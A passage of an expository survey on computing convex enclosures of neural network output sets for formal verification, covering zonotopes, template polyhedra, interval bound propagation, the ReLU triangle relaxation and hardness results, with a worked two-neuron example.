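# Convex over-approximations of neural network output sets for formal verification

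## Networks, output sets and sound enclosures

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove this, because even a tiny range of real-valued inputs has infinitely many members. A common approach is to compute a simple shape that contains every output the network can produce for the given inputs, and then check the property on the shape. If every point of the shape has the property, every actual output has it too. Most of these shapes are convex, meaning that they contain the line segment between any two of their points. Examples include boxes, polyhedra and zonotopes, which are the images of boxes under affine maps. Tropical polyhedra, which are built on the operations of maximum and addition, are in general not convex.

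A convex enclosure of the output set nearly always contains some points that the network can never output. These extra points result from using a shape simple enough to compute with. They also cause proofs to fail, because a property may hold for all the real outputs but not at an extra point. Most of the theory is about keeping the extra region small, or at least away from points where the property fails.

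Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. The properties to verify are therefore partial requirements, such as robustness (a small change to the input doesn't change the label) or a rule that a network-controlled robot never exceeds a speed limit.

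### Networks and the questions asked of them

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ, and applies an activation function σ to the result:

ẑₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  zₖ = σ(ẑₖ)

The first step is an affine map, and each coordinate of ẑₖ is the pre-activation of one neuron. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, t), which acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron with a positive pre-activation is "on" and passes the value unchanged; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Many networks have no activation in the last layer. Keeping the two steps separate, as Albarghouthi does, is useful because affine maps preserve convexity, while a ReLU layer often maps a convex set to a non-convex one.

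The inputs usually form an input box, in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval. For an image, the box might allow every pixel to move by at most ε from its original value. The output set is the set of all outputs the network produces for inputs in the box. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification problem as showing that x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y, where X is a given input set and Y is a given set of acceptable outputs. This means that the output set must lie inside Y.

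A classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the largest score. (A final softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can ignore it.) It picks label i for every input in the box exactly when yⱼ − yᵢ stays below zero for every other label j. Each of these differences is a linear function of the output, and the verifier needs the maximum of each over the output set, so ten labels require nine maximisation problems. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) formulates robustness this way, but with the sign reversed, so that it minimises the lead of the true label. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) also folds the last affine layer into the objective by subtracting the two labels' rows of the last weight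 matrix.

### What an enclosure can prove

An enclosure E of the output set S satisfies S ⊆ E. If E ⊆ Y, then S ⊆ Y and the property holds. If E is not contained in Y, the property may hold or fail, because the points of E outside Y may all lie outside S. The verifier must then return "unknown" unless it finds an input whose output violates the property.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier also proves every true property and never returns "unknown". In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) use a numerical version of completeness, which requires the computed output bounds to be exact in all cases. Verifiers that rely on a single enclosure are typically sound but incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the whole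 output space is a sound enclosure of any output set. These definitions assume exact arithmetic. Floating-point rounding can break a guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic, a problem that Liu and colleagues set aside.

### A network with two neurons

Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021), in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, use a network small enough to draw. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and one layer of two ReLU neurons:

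y1 = max(0, x1 − x2 − 1)

y2 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 1)

Let h1 and h2 be the two pre-activations. The corners of the input box travel through the layer as follows.

| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations (h1, h2) | Output (y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the ReLUs are applied, the possible values of (h1, h2) form a square of area 8 standing on one corner. h1 ranges from −3 to 1 and h2 from −1 to 3. Both neurons are therefore unstable, meaning each can be on or off depending on the input.

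Two neurons allow four on/off patterns, but one of them never occurs. If neuron 1 is on, then x1 > 1 + x2 ≥ 0, and so h2 = x1 + (x2 + 1) is positive as well. The other three patterns each contribute a piece of the output set:

- Both neurons are on for inputs in the triangle with corners (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). The layer is affine there, and sends this triangle to the one with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The input triangle has area 1/2, the affine map doubles areas, and the output triangle has area 1.
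- Only neuron 2 is on. Then y1 = 0 while y2 takes every value from 0 to 3, which gives a vertical segment.
- Both neurons are off, and the output is the origin.

The output set is the union of a triangle of area 1, with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the line segment from (0, 2) to (0, 3). It is not convex, because (1, 1) and (0, 3) are outputs but their midpoint (0.5, 2) is not.

Goubault and colleagues pose two properties for this network.

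**P1.** y2 ≥ y1 for every input in the box.

**P2.** y1 ≤ 0.5 whenever x1 lies in [−0.25, 0.25], whatever the value of x2.

Both are true. For P1, h2 − h1 = 2x2 + 2, which is never negative, and the ReLU preserves order. P1 has no slack, because the two outputs are equal along the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and are both zero whenever both neurons are off. P2 does have slack, since the largest possible y1 is 0.25 when x1 is at most 0.25 and x2 is at least −1.

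### Why the output set is a union of polytopes

The same case analysis works for any ReLU network. For a fixed on/off pattern of all the neurons, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, so the whole network is a single affine map on the inputs that produce the pattern. Linear inequalities select those inputs from the box, so they form a polytope, which is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. An affine map sends a polytope to a polytope, so the output set is a union of polytopes, one for each pattern that occurs.

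*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) turns this into a layer-by-layer algorithm. A layer of n neurons has 2^n patterns, so it can split each incoming polytope into as many as 2^n pieces, and every piece enters the next layer separately. The verification tool in *NNV* (2020) handles the neurons of a layer one at a time, and each step can split a polyhedron in two.

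Given the exact polytopes, one can maximise a linear function by solving a linear program on each and keeping the largest value. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) uses exact reachable sets for optimisation in this way. However, Liu and colleagues describe the number of polytopes as growing exponentially with each layer, which makes this approach difficult.

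### Why exact bounds are hard

Even a cleverer algorithm almost certainly could not avoid the enumeration in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on the input and output of a ReLU network. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time. Finding a violation is the NP-complete problem, and proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is equally intractable in general.

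Their argument encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true/false values for variables so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause is an "or" of three literals, which are variables or their negations. Inputs near 0 stand for false and inputs near 1 for true, and the expression 1 − x negates a variable x. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network sums these values over all n clauses, and the sum is n only if every clause is true. The network can therefore reach the required output of n only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

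Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two gaps in Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness. First, the proof did not show that a violating input, if one exists, has a description of reasonable length, which membership in NP requires. Second, its method for keeping inputs close to 0 or 1 failed. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0 and so is allowed. (Requiring exactly ε would leave only x = 0 and x = 1.) Sälzer and Lange also strengthen the theorem by proving NP-hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They trace the difficulty to finding the on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons. Once that pattern is fixed, the problem can be solved with a linear program, so it takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. Neurons whose sign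 is known over the whole input box need no guess, so in practice the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons.

A network with few inputs can be verified by checking all its linear regions. With ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer, there are at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and checking them all takes roughly that long. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this brute-force method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time. It also proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time enclosure method can guarantee bounds within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

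Verification can still succeed on particular networks. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore, in principle, 2^300 activation patterns. Their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

### What convexity costs, and where

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For the two-neuron network, the hull of the output set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Its area is 1.5, compared with 1 for the output set itself, but the extra area does not weaken the bounds for linear properties.

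A linear function c·y has the same maximum over the convex hull of S as over S itself. Every point y of the hull is a weighted average of points s₁, …, sₘ of S, with non-negative weights λᵢ that sum to 1. Then c·y = Σ λᵢ (c·sᵢ), which cannot exceed the largest c·sᵢ, so the maximum over the hull is no greater than the maximum over S. It is also no smaller, because the hull contains S.

For example, P1 requires the maximum of y1 − y2 to be at most zero. At the three corners of the hull, y1 − y2 equals 0, 0 and −3, so the hull proves P1 without losing precision. The same holds for any number of linear requirements combined, because the verifier can check them one by one. Whenever the acceptable set Y is closed and convex, the output set fits inside Y exactly when the hull does.

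A convex enclosure may not be enough when Y is not convex, for instance when the output must avoid some bounded region. P2 has this form if it is stated as a requirement that the pairs (x1, y1) over the full input box avoid the rectangle where x1 lies in [−0.25, 0.25] and y1 exceeds 0.5. The true pairs form a segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their hull is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose upper edge reaches y1 = 0.625 at x1 = 0.25. The hull therefore overlaps the forbidden rectangle, and Goubault and colleagues conclude that convex abstractions cannot prove P2. This is correct for a single convex enclosure of these pairs over the whole input box, but too strong as a claim about convex methods. If a verifier first restricts the input box to x1 ∈ [−0.25, 0.25], it only has to maximize y1, a linear objective, and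 adding up the interval endpoints gives the exact maximum of 0.25, which is below 0.5.

Maximizing a linear function over the convex hull of the final output set gives the function's exact maximum over the set itself. Finding that maximum is NP-hard, so computing the hull in a form that a linear program can handle is as hard as the original problem. Practical methods therefore construct a set larger than the hull, for example by relaxing each ReLU separately. The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU.

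Precision is also lost between layers. The next layer is not a linear function of the previous layer's output, so the averaging argument no longer applies, and a surplus point such as (0.5, 2) may lead to a final output that no input produces. Mao and colleagues prove that even if a layer-by-layer relaxation uses the tightest convex set at each layer, it can do no better than passing the entire convex hull of each intermediate set through the rest of the network.

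### Describing a convex set

A half-space description of a polytope lists linear inequalities, Cy ≤ d. A vertex description lists its corners, and the polytope is their convex hull. The hull in the example has the half-space description y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ y1, 2y1 + y2 ≤ 3 and the vertex description (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 3). The choice of description hardly matters in the plane, but it can determine whether a computation is possible in high dimension. For example, an input box for a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image needs 1,568 inequalities or 2^784 corners.

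Affine maps are trivial to apply to a set described by its corners, since one maps each corner and takes the hull of the results. Describing the set by inequalities makes it trivial to cut along a plane, as splitting on the sign of a neuron requires. An exact ReLU computation needs both operations in turn, and *NNV* identifies two main limits on scaling the polyhedron method: the conversion between the two descriptions and the computation needed for affine maps on polyhedra.

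A third description records no corners or faces. The support function of a set S gives, for each direction d, the largest value of d·y over the points y of S. For the running example it is

h(d) = max(0, d1 + d2, 3d2),

with one term for each corner of the hull. By the averaging argument, S and its hull have the same support function. A closed convex set is also fully determined by its support function, as the set of all y with d·y ≤ h(d) for every d. An enclosure E of S is sound only if its support function is at least that of S in every direction, and for a closed convex E that condition is also sufficient. Each linear property asks for a single value of this function. P1 asks for h(1, −1), which is 0.

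### Measures of tightness

There are several ways to measure how much larger an enclosure is than the set it encloses, and they can rank the same enclosures differently.

Area, or volume in higher dimensions, is the obvious measure for a picture, and Goubault and colleagues use it for the running example. However, thin parts of a set don't count towards its area. The segment from (0, 2) to (0, 3) adds nothing to the area of 1, yet it contains the largest value of y2. If x1 ranges only over [−1, 0], neuron 1 is never on and the output set shrinks to a segment, so any enclosure with positive area is infinitely too large by this measure. Volume also exaggerates small errors in high dimensions. A box that is 5% too wide along each of 100 axes has about 130 times the correct volume. Area also doesn't show where the excess lies, which determines whether a proof succeeds.

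Interval width measures the range of each output separately. It takes little computation but ignores every relation between outputs. In the running example, the box with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 3] gets a perfect score because both intervals are exact, but it cannot prove P1 because it contains the point (1, 0).

The gap in a chosen direction d is the support function of the enclosure minus that of the true set. The proof of a linear property succeeds exactly when the gap in the property's direction does not exceed its slack. P1 has zero slack, so any gap in the direction (1, −1) makes the proof fail, and the box just described has a gap of 1. A small gap in one direction does not imply a small gap in others. Computing the gap also requires the true maximum, which is unknown for large networks, so researchers substitute the value at the worst input that an attack algorithm can find. Salman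 and colleagues bounded the smallest change to an image that flips its label, using the best relaxation of each layer for a guaranteed lower bound and a gradient-based attack for an upper bound. The upper bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the lower one. That ratio alone does not show how much of the difference comes from the relaxation and how much from the attack missing a smaller change.

Users of a verifier care most about the share of properties it proves. Wong and Kolter report a digit classifier whose error is proven to stay below 5.8% under any change of at most 0.1 per pixel. That bound counts images the network already gets wrong, images that an allowed change can make it misclassify, and images where only the proof failed. It depends on the network as much as on the enclosure, because Wong and Kolter trained theirs to do well under their own relaxation. The share of proven properties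 also doesn't measure how close a failed proof came, and if the properties have plenty of slack, a crude enclosure scores as well as a tight one. For example, plain intervals and the exact output set both prove P2 when the input box is cut down to x1 ∈ [−0.25, 0.25].

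## Enclosing the image of a box under an affine map

The first half of a layer applies the affine map x ↦ Wx + b to the input box. The image is a convex polytope with a short, exact description, so a verifier loses precision at this stage only if it encloses the image in a simpler shape. Many methods do this because the ReLU that follows acts on each coordinate separately and is easiest to apply to a box.

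### The exact image is a zonotope

Let the box have centre c and radii r₁, …, rₘ, so that input xⱼ ranges over [cⱼ − rⱼ, cⱼ + rⱼ]. Every point of the box has the form xⱼ = cⱼ + βⱼrⱼ with each βⱼ in [−1, 1], and every choice of the βⱼ gives a point of the box. Write Wⱼ for the jth column of W, which holds the weights from input j to all the neurons. Then

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + β₁r₁W₁ + … + βₘrₘWₘ.

As the βⱼ range independently over [−1, 1], the right-hand side takes every value in the zonotope with centre Wc + b and one generator rⱼWⱼ per input. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) picture a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube, which here is the cube of all β values.

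A second affine map, with matrix V and offset a, preserves this form. It sends the centre z to Vz + a and each generator g to Vg. We can therefore compute the image under any number of consecutive affine maps exactly, using only matrix multiplications and vector additions.

In the two-neuron network, the box has centre (0, 0) and radii 1. The pre-activations h1 = x1 − x2 − 1 and h2 = x1 + x2 + 1 give a zonotope with centre (−1, 1) and generators (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Adding each generator to the centre or subtracting it gives the four corners of the tilted square. The area of a zonotope in the plane is four times the sum of |det(g, g′)| over all pairs of generators. The only pair has determinant 2, which confirms the area of 8.

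### Corners, facets and generators

Every corner of the zonotope comes from a corner of the box, where each βⱼ is 1 or −1, but most corners of a high-dimensional box land inside the zonotope. For m generators in n dimensions, the number of corners is at most

2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. For m ≥ n, the zonotope reaches this number if any n of its generators are linearly independent. Stinson, Gleich and Constantine (2016), in *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices*, ask only that no generator is zero and no two are parallel. That is enough in the plane but not in three dimensions. Three non-parallel generators lying in one plane produce a hexagon, which has 6 corners, while the formula gives 8.

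A zonotope's facets are its faces of dimension n − 1, and a half-space description needs one inequality for each. A zonotope has at most 2 · C(m, n−1) facets, according to *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019).

These counts grow quickly. With 20 generators in 5 dimensions, there can be 10,072 corners and 9,690 facets. The corners take 50,360 numbers to store and the inequalities take 58,140, but the centre and generators take only 105. A 784-pixel image feeding a layer of 10 neurons can produce a zonotope with about 6 × 10²⁰ corners, but its centre and generators take only 7,850 numbers.

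Listing the corners is also slow in practice. The algorithm of Stinson and colleagues draws a random direction and computes the corner farthest along it. On a 5-dimensional example with 20 generators, it had found 9,760 of the 10,072 corners after ten billion draws. It rarely finds a corner where the surface is almost flat, because such a corner is the farthest one along few directions.

Applying a linear map to a set in half-space form can also be difficult. Kochdumper and Althoff note that it is simple when the map's matrix is invertible, but that otherwise the amount of computation grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer with fewer neurons than inputs never has an invertible matrix.

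### The support function

Verifiers can work with the generators directly because the support function has a closed formula. For a direction d,

d·(Wx + b) = d·(Wc + b) + Σⱼ βⱼ rⱼ (d·Wⱼ).

Each βⱼ appears in a single term, so the terms can be maximised one at a time. The best choice is βⱼ = 1 where d·Wⱼ is positive and βⱼ = −1 where it is negative. The largest value is therefore

h(d) = d·(Wc + b) + Σⱼ rⱼ |d·Wⱼ|.

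This formula is exact and needs roughly nm multiplications and no linear program. The formula for the smallest value in direction d has a minus sign before the sum. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, use that minimum in the control loop of a simulated quadrotor with a suspended load. At each time step, their controller evaluates linear safety conditions over a zonotope of possible states instead of at one estimated state.

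The signs of the βⱼ also identify a corner of the input box where the maximum occurs. For a single affine map, if a linear property fails on the zonotope, this corner is a counterexample. With activation functions, the zonotope may contain points the network cannot output, so the input is only a candidate counterexample, and Koller and colleagues run it through the network to check.

### Tightest enclosures with fixed face directions

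A template polyhedron is a polyhedron whose face directions d₁, …, dₖ are fixed in advance, so only the position of each face has to be computed. The tightest one containing the image is the set of all points z with dᵢ·z ≤ h(dᵢ) for every i, where h is the support function of the image. Any smaller bound would cut off a point of the image where dᵢ·z is largest. Computing the polyhedron therefore takes one evaluation of h per direction.

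Boxes, zones and octagons are all templates. Let μ = Wc + b, let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to neuron i, and let z = Wx + b. The formula for h gives these bounds:

- **Intervals:** μᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ|wᵢⱼ| ≤ zᵢ ≤ μᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ|wᵢⱼ|
- **Differences:** zᵢ − zₖ ≤ μᵢ − μₖ + Σⱼ rⱼ|wᵢⱼ − wₖⱼ|
- **Sums:** zᵢ + zₖ ≤ μᵢ + μₖ + Σⱼ rⱼ|wᵢⱼ + wₖⱼ|, with the matching lower bound μᵢ + μₖ − Σⱼ rⱼ|wᵢⱼ + wₖⱼ|

The interval bounds define the tightest box. Adding bounds on the pairwise differences between neuron values gives the tightest zone, and adding bounds on the pairwise sums as well gives the tightest octagon. For n neurons, a box needs 2n directions, a zone n² + n and an octagon 2n². At one evaluation per direction, a layer of 100 neurons needs 200 evaluations for a box, 10,100 for a zone and 20,000 for an octagon.

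The difference bound is useful because it subtracts the weights before taking absolute values, whereas subtracting one neuron's interval from another's ignores the inputs they share. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same effect for a sum. Let A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables in [−1, 1]. Adding the intervals of A and B gives [−5, 9], but the sum simplifies to 2 + z, whose range is [1, 3].

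Goubault and colleagues derive the same bounds from the interval endpoints, treating positive and negative weights separately. They point out that the standard zone method from program analysis would do no better than intervals on the two-neuron network and find no relation between the variables. Their own zones also bound differences between pre-activations and inputs, such as −2 ≤ h1 − x1 ≤ 0, and they rewrite these bounds in max-plus algebra.

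More directions give a closer fit, but the number required rises steeply with dimension. In *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018) study how sets of states evolve in linear dynamical systems. They give a bound on the number of directions a polyhedron needs to approximate a set to within a fraction ε of the set's size. The bound is on the order of 1/ε^(n−1) in n dimensions and 1/√ε in the plane. They therefore split the variables into pairs and enclose the values of each pair in a polygon. This loses the relations between variables in different pairs, but it let them handle a system with more than 10,000 variables.

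### The two-neuron network before its ReLUs

For the running example, the support function of the image is

h(d) = −d1 + d2 + |d1 + d2| + |d2 − d1|.

Eight evaluations produce all the bounds in the table. The last column lists the best upper bound on h1 − h2 that each shape gives.

| Enclosure | Constraints added at this row | Area | Bound on h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −3 ≤ h1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ h2 ≤ 3 | 16 | 2 |
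| Zone | −4 ≤ h1 − h2 ≤ 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Octagon | −2 ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ 2 | 8 | 0 |
| True image | none | 8 | 0 |

The box is a square of side 4, so its area is 16. The difference bounds cut off its corners at (1, −1) and (−3, 3), and the sum bounds cut off its corners at (1, 3) and (−3, −1). Each cut removes a right triangle with two sides of length 2, which has area 2. The remaining set has area 16 − 4 · 2 = 8. The true image lies inside this set and has the same area, so the two sets coincide.

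The zone is 50% larger than the image, but it is still enough to prove h1 ≤ h2, and therefore P1. A classifier's robustness depends only on differences between outputs, such as h1 − h2, so if its last layer has no activation function, the zone bounds lose no precision in that layer.

### When an octagon is exact

In the plane, every edge of a zonotope is parallel to one of its generators. The generators (1, 1) and (−1, 1) therefore produce edges along the two diagonals, and an octagon has faces in those directions. An octagon is exact for a two-neuron layer if each input either reaches only one neuron or reaches both with weights of equal absolute value. With more neurons, an octagon is exact only if every facet of the zonotope is a bound on one variable or on a sum or difference of two, which arbitrary weights seldom produce.

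A small change to the weights can make even the tightest octagon inexact. Goubault and colleagues map (x1, x2) to (0.9x1 + 1.1x2, 1.1x1 − 0.9x2) on the same input box. The image is a square of area 8.08 whose sides are about 6 degrees off the diagonals. The tightest box has area 16, the tightest zone 12.76, and the tightest octagon 9.52, about 18% more than the image.

The ratio of the octagon's area to the image's area can be infinite for thin images. If a single input in [−1, 1] feeds two neurons with weights 1 and 2, the image is a line segment with no area. The tightest octagon around it is a parallelogram of area 4.

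### What re-boxing costs

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of any method for bounding a whole network. It computes the tightest box around the image of each layer's input box and passes the result to the next layer. Even though each box is optimal for its own layer, the errors compound from layer to layer. Researchers on dynamical systems call this the wrapping effect.

Rotating the square [−1, 1]² by 45 degrees keeps its area at 4, but the tightest axis-aligned box around it has area 8. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and boxing it again gives an area of 16, although the original square would fit a box of area 4 after the same two rotations. The area of the computed box doubles with each rotation, so after eight rotations, when the square is back where it started, the box has 256 times the square's area.

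Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derive exactly how much precision is lost by boxing after each layer in networks without activation functions. If an input box with radii r passes through weight matrices W and then V, the tightest box around the final image has radii |VW|r, while boxing after each layer gives |V||W|r, where |·| takes the absolute value of each entry. The second box can be larger because contributions of opposite sign that travel through different neurons can cancel in VW but not in |V||W|. For two 45-degree rotations, the top-left entry is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 in VW and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in |V||W|.

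Re-boxing between two layers preserves precision for every input box if and only if, for each input and each output, all nonzero contributions through the middle layer have the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but they restrict what a network can compute. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that the condition is severe even when weights can be negative, because only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix can be chosen freely.

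For randomly initialised weights, the ratio of the tightest radii to the computed ones falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Krukowski and colleagues calculate the growth for random orthogonal maps, which preserve lengths and angles. In a large dimension n, each re-boxing multiplies the side lengths by about √(2n/π). For n = 100 that is a factor of 8 per layer, or about a billion after ten layers. The tightest box around the true final image is only about 8 times as wide as the original. (The maps must be random for this result. Reordering the coordinates is also an orthogonal map, and it loses nothing.)

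Networks have ReLUs between the affine maps, so a verifier can't simply multiply the matrices together. But if no neuron is unstable over the input box, the network is affine there, and all the looseness of interval propagation comes from re-boxing. Re-boxing can even make a neuron with a fixed sign appear unstable, because the inflated interval crosses zero.

How much precision intervals lose depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that re-boxing loses almost no precision in networks trained to minimise their own interval bounds, but these networks are less accurate on ordinary inputs. Training methods that don't use interval bounds barely improved the tightness.

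For a conventionally trained network, the remedy is to carry the generators from layer to layer and compute a box only when a bound is needed. Krukowski and colleagues tested this with affine arithmetic, which represents sets as zonotopes, and with doubletons, which keep a separate set of generators for accumulated errors. Both are exact on affine layers. They gave bounds of similar size on whole networks, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large ones. The image of a zonotope under a ReLU is generally not a zonotope, so both methods have to over-approximate at that step.

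### Hexatopes and octatopes

A zonotope is the affine image of a box. In *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) replace the box with more flexible sets. A hexatope is the affine image of a zone, and an octatope is the affine image of an octagon. They call the set being mapped the kernel. If the kernel can be any polytope, the result is a linear star set. Applying an affine map to any of these sets changes only the centre and the generators, not the kernel, so the image is computed exactly.

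These shapes have no advantage for the image of a box, which is already a zonotope. They become useful when a verifier splits on the sign of a neuron, which cuts the set in two. In the running example, neuron 1 is on when x1 − x2 ≥ 1. This is a difference constraint on the kernel, so a hexatope represents that part of the set exactly, as a triangle of area 1 in the (h1, h2) plane. A zonotope's kernel must be a box, and the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs, x1 ∈ [0, 1] and x2 ∈ [−1, 0], has an image of area 2. With weights such as 0.9 and 1.1, the cut would be neither a difference nor a sum constraint, so hexatopes and octatopes would also have to approximate it.

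Bak and colleagues place hexatopes and octatopes between zonotopes and star sets in expressive power. This ordering holds only if the number of kernel variables is fixed. The set 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 ≤ … ≤ xₚ ≤ 1 is a zone, and it is also a simplex with p + 1 corners. An affine map can send those corners to any p + 1 points, so every polytope is a hexatope if the kernel can have enough variables. The difference from star sets is then in the size of the description and the computation needed to optimise over it.

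For a zonotope, optimising a linear function takes one pass over the generators, while a star set needs a general linear program. Hexatopes fall between the two in difficulty because the problem reduces to minimum-cost flow, which means sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Each kernel variable becomes a node, each constraint xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ b becomes an edge with cost b, and the coefficients of the objective become the demands at the nodes. With p variables, q constraints and a largest coefficient C, the Out-of-Kilter algorithm takes on the order of (q² + qp log p) · C steps. Other flow algorithms have bounds that don't depend on C, and Bak and colleagues knew of no such algorithm for general linear programs. Representing each xᵢ as half the difference of two new variables reduces an octatope to a hexatope with twice as many variables.

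Their experiments used star sets to compute exact output sets for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. This requires determining whether each neuron's sign is fixed. The verifier also keeps a second shape that takes less computation and uses it as a filter, solving linear programs for a neuron's bounds only if the filter can't determine the sign. After each cut, the filter shape may need tightening, which requires solving more linear programs. The table shows the numbers for one property of one network.

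| Filter | Programs for neuron bounds | Programs for tightening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, cuts ignored | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, tightened | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

The octatope left the fewest neuron bounds to compute, not far above the 1,886 that a perfect filter would leave, but tightening it took more linear programs than it saved. In all seven test cases, the octatope needed the most linear programs in total and the zonotope that ignored cuts needed the fewest.

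Flow algorithms were not faster in practice either, despite their theoretical advantage. An off-the-shelf flow solver took about 1.9 milliseconds per problem, compared with 0.17 milliseconds for the commercial linear-programming solver Gurobi. The flow solver also failed on 0.65% of the problems for numerical reasons. Bak and colleagues conclude that both the tightening step and the flow solvers must improve before octatopes can speed up verification overall.

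## Enclosing a single activation function

The affine half of a layer gives each neuron an interval [l, u] of possible pre-activations. Let s be the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron and z = max(0, s) its output. Only an unstable neuron needs an over-approximation.

A neuron is unstable when its pre-activation s has bounds l < 0 < u. The graph of its output z against s is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises with slope 1 to (u, u). Interval propagation encloses this graph in the box l ≤ s ≤ u, 0 ≤ z ≤ u, which has area (u − l)u. The box gives the exact range of z but discards the relation between z and s, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. For example, it allows z = u even when s is negative.

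### The triangle relaxation

The convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph consists of two sides of this triangle, so the triangle contains it. Any convex set that contains the graph must contain the three corners, and therefore the whole triangle.

Its three sides give three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

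For a ReLU y = max(0, s) with input bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation consists of the points (s, y) that satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). The last inequality bounds y above by the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The bounds l ≤ s ≤ u follow from these three inequalities, so the verifier doesn't need to add them. The triangle has base |l| and height u, so its area is |l|u/2. The largest vertical error is at s = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes every value from 0 to |l|u/(u − l).

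*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives this proof and also shows that the upper inequality is an edge of the hull, so dropping it would enlarge the set. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) credits the use of this hull in network verification to a 2017 paper by Ehlers. No convex relaxation based only on the neuron's interval [l, u] can be tighter than this hull, but one that also uses the neuron's individual inputs sometimes can be.

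### The same triangle from an integer program

Exact verifiers often describe a ReLU with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. The standard "big-M" encoding adds a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ uδ,  z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

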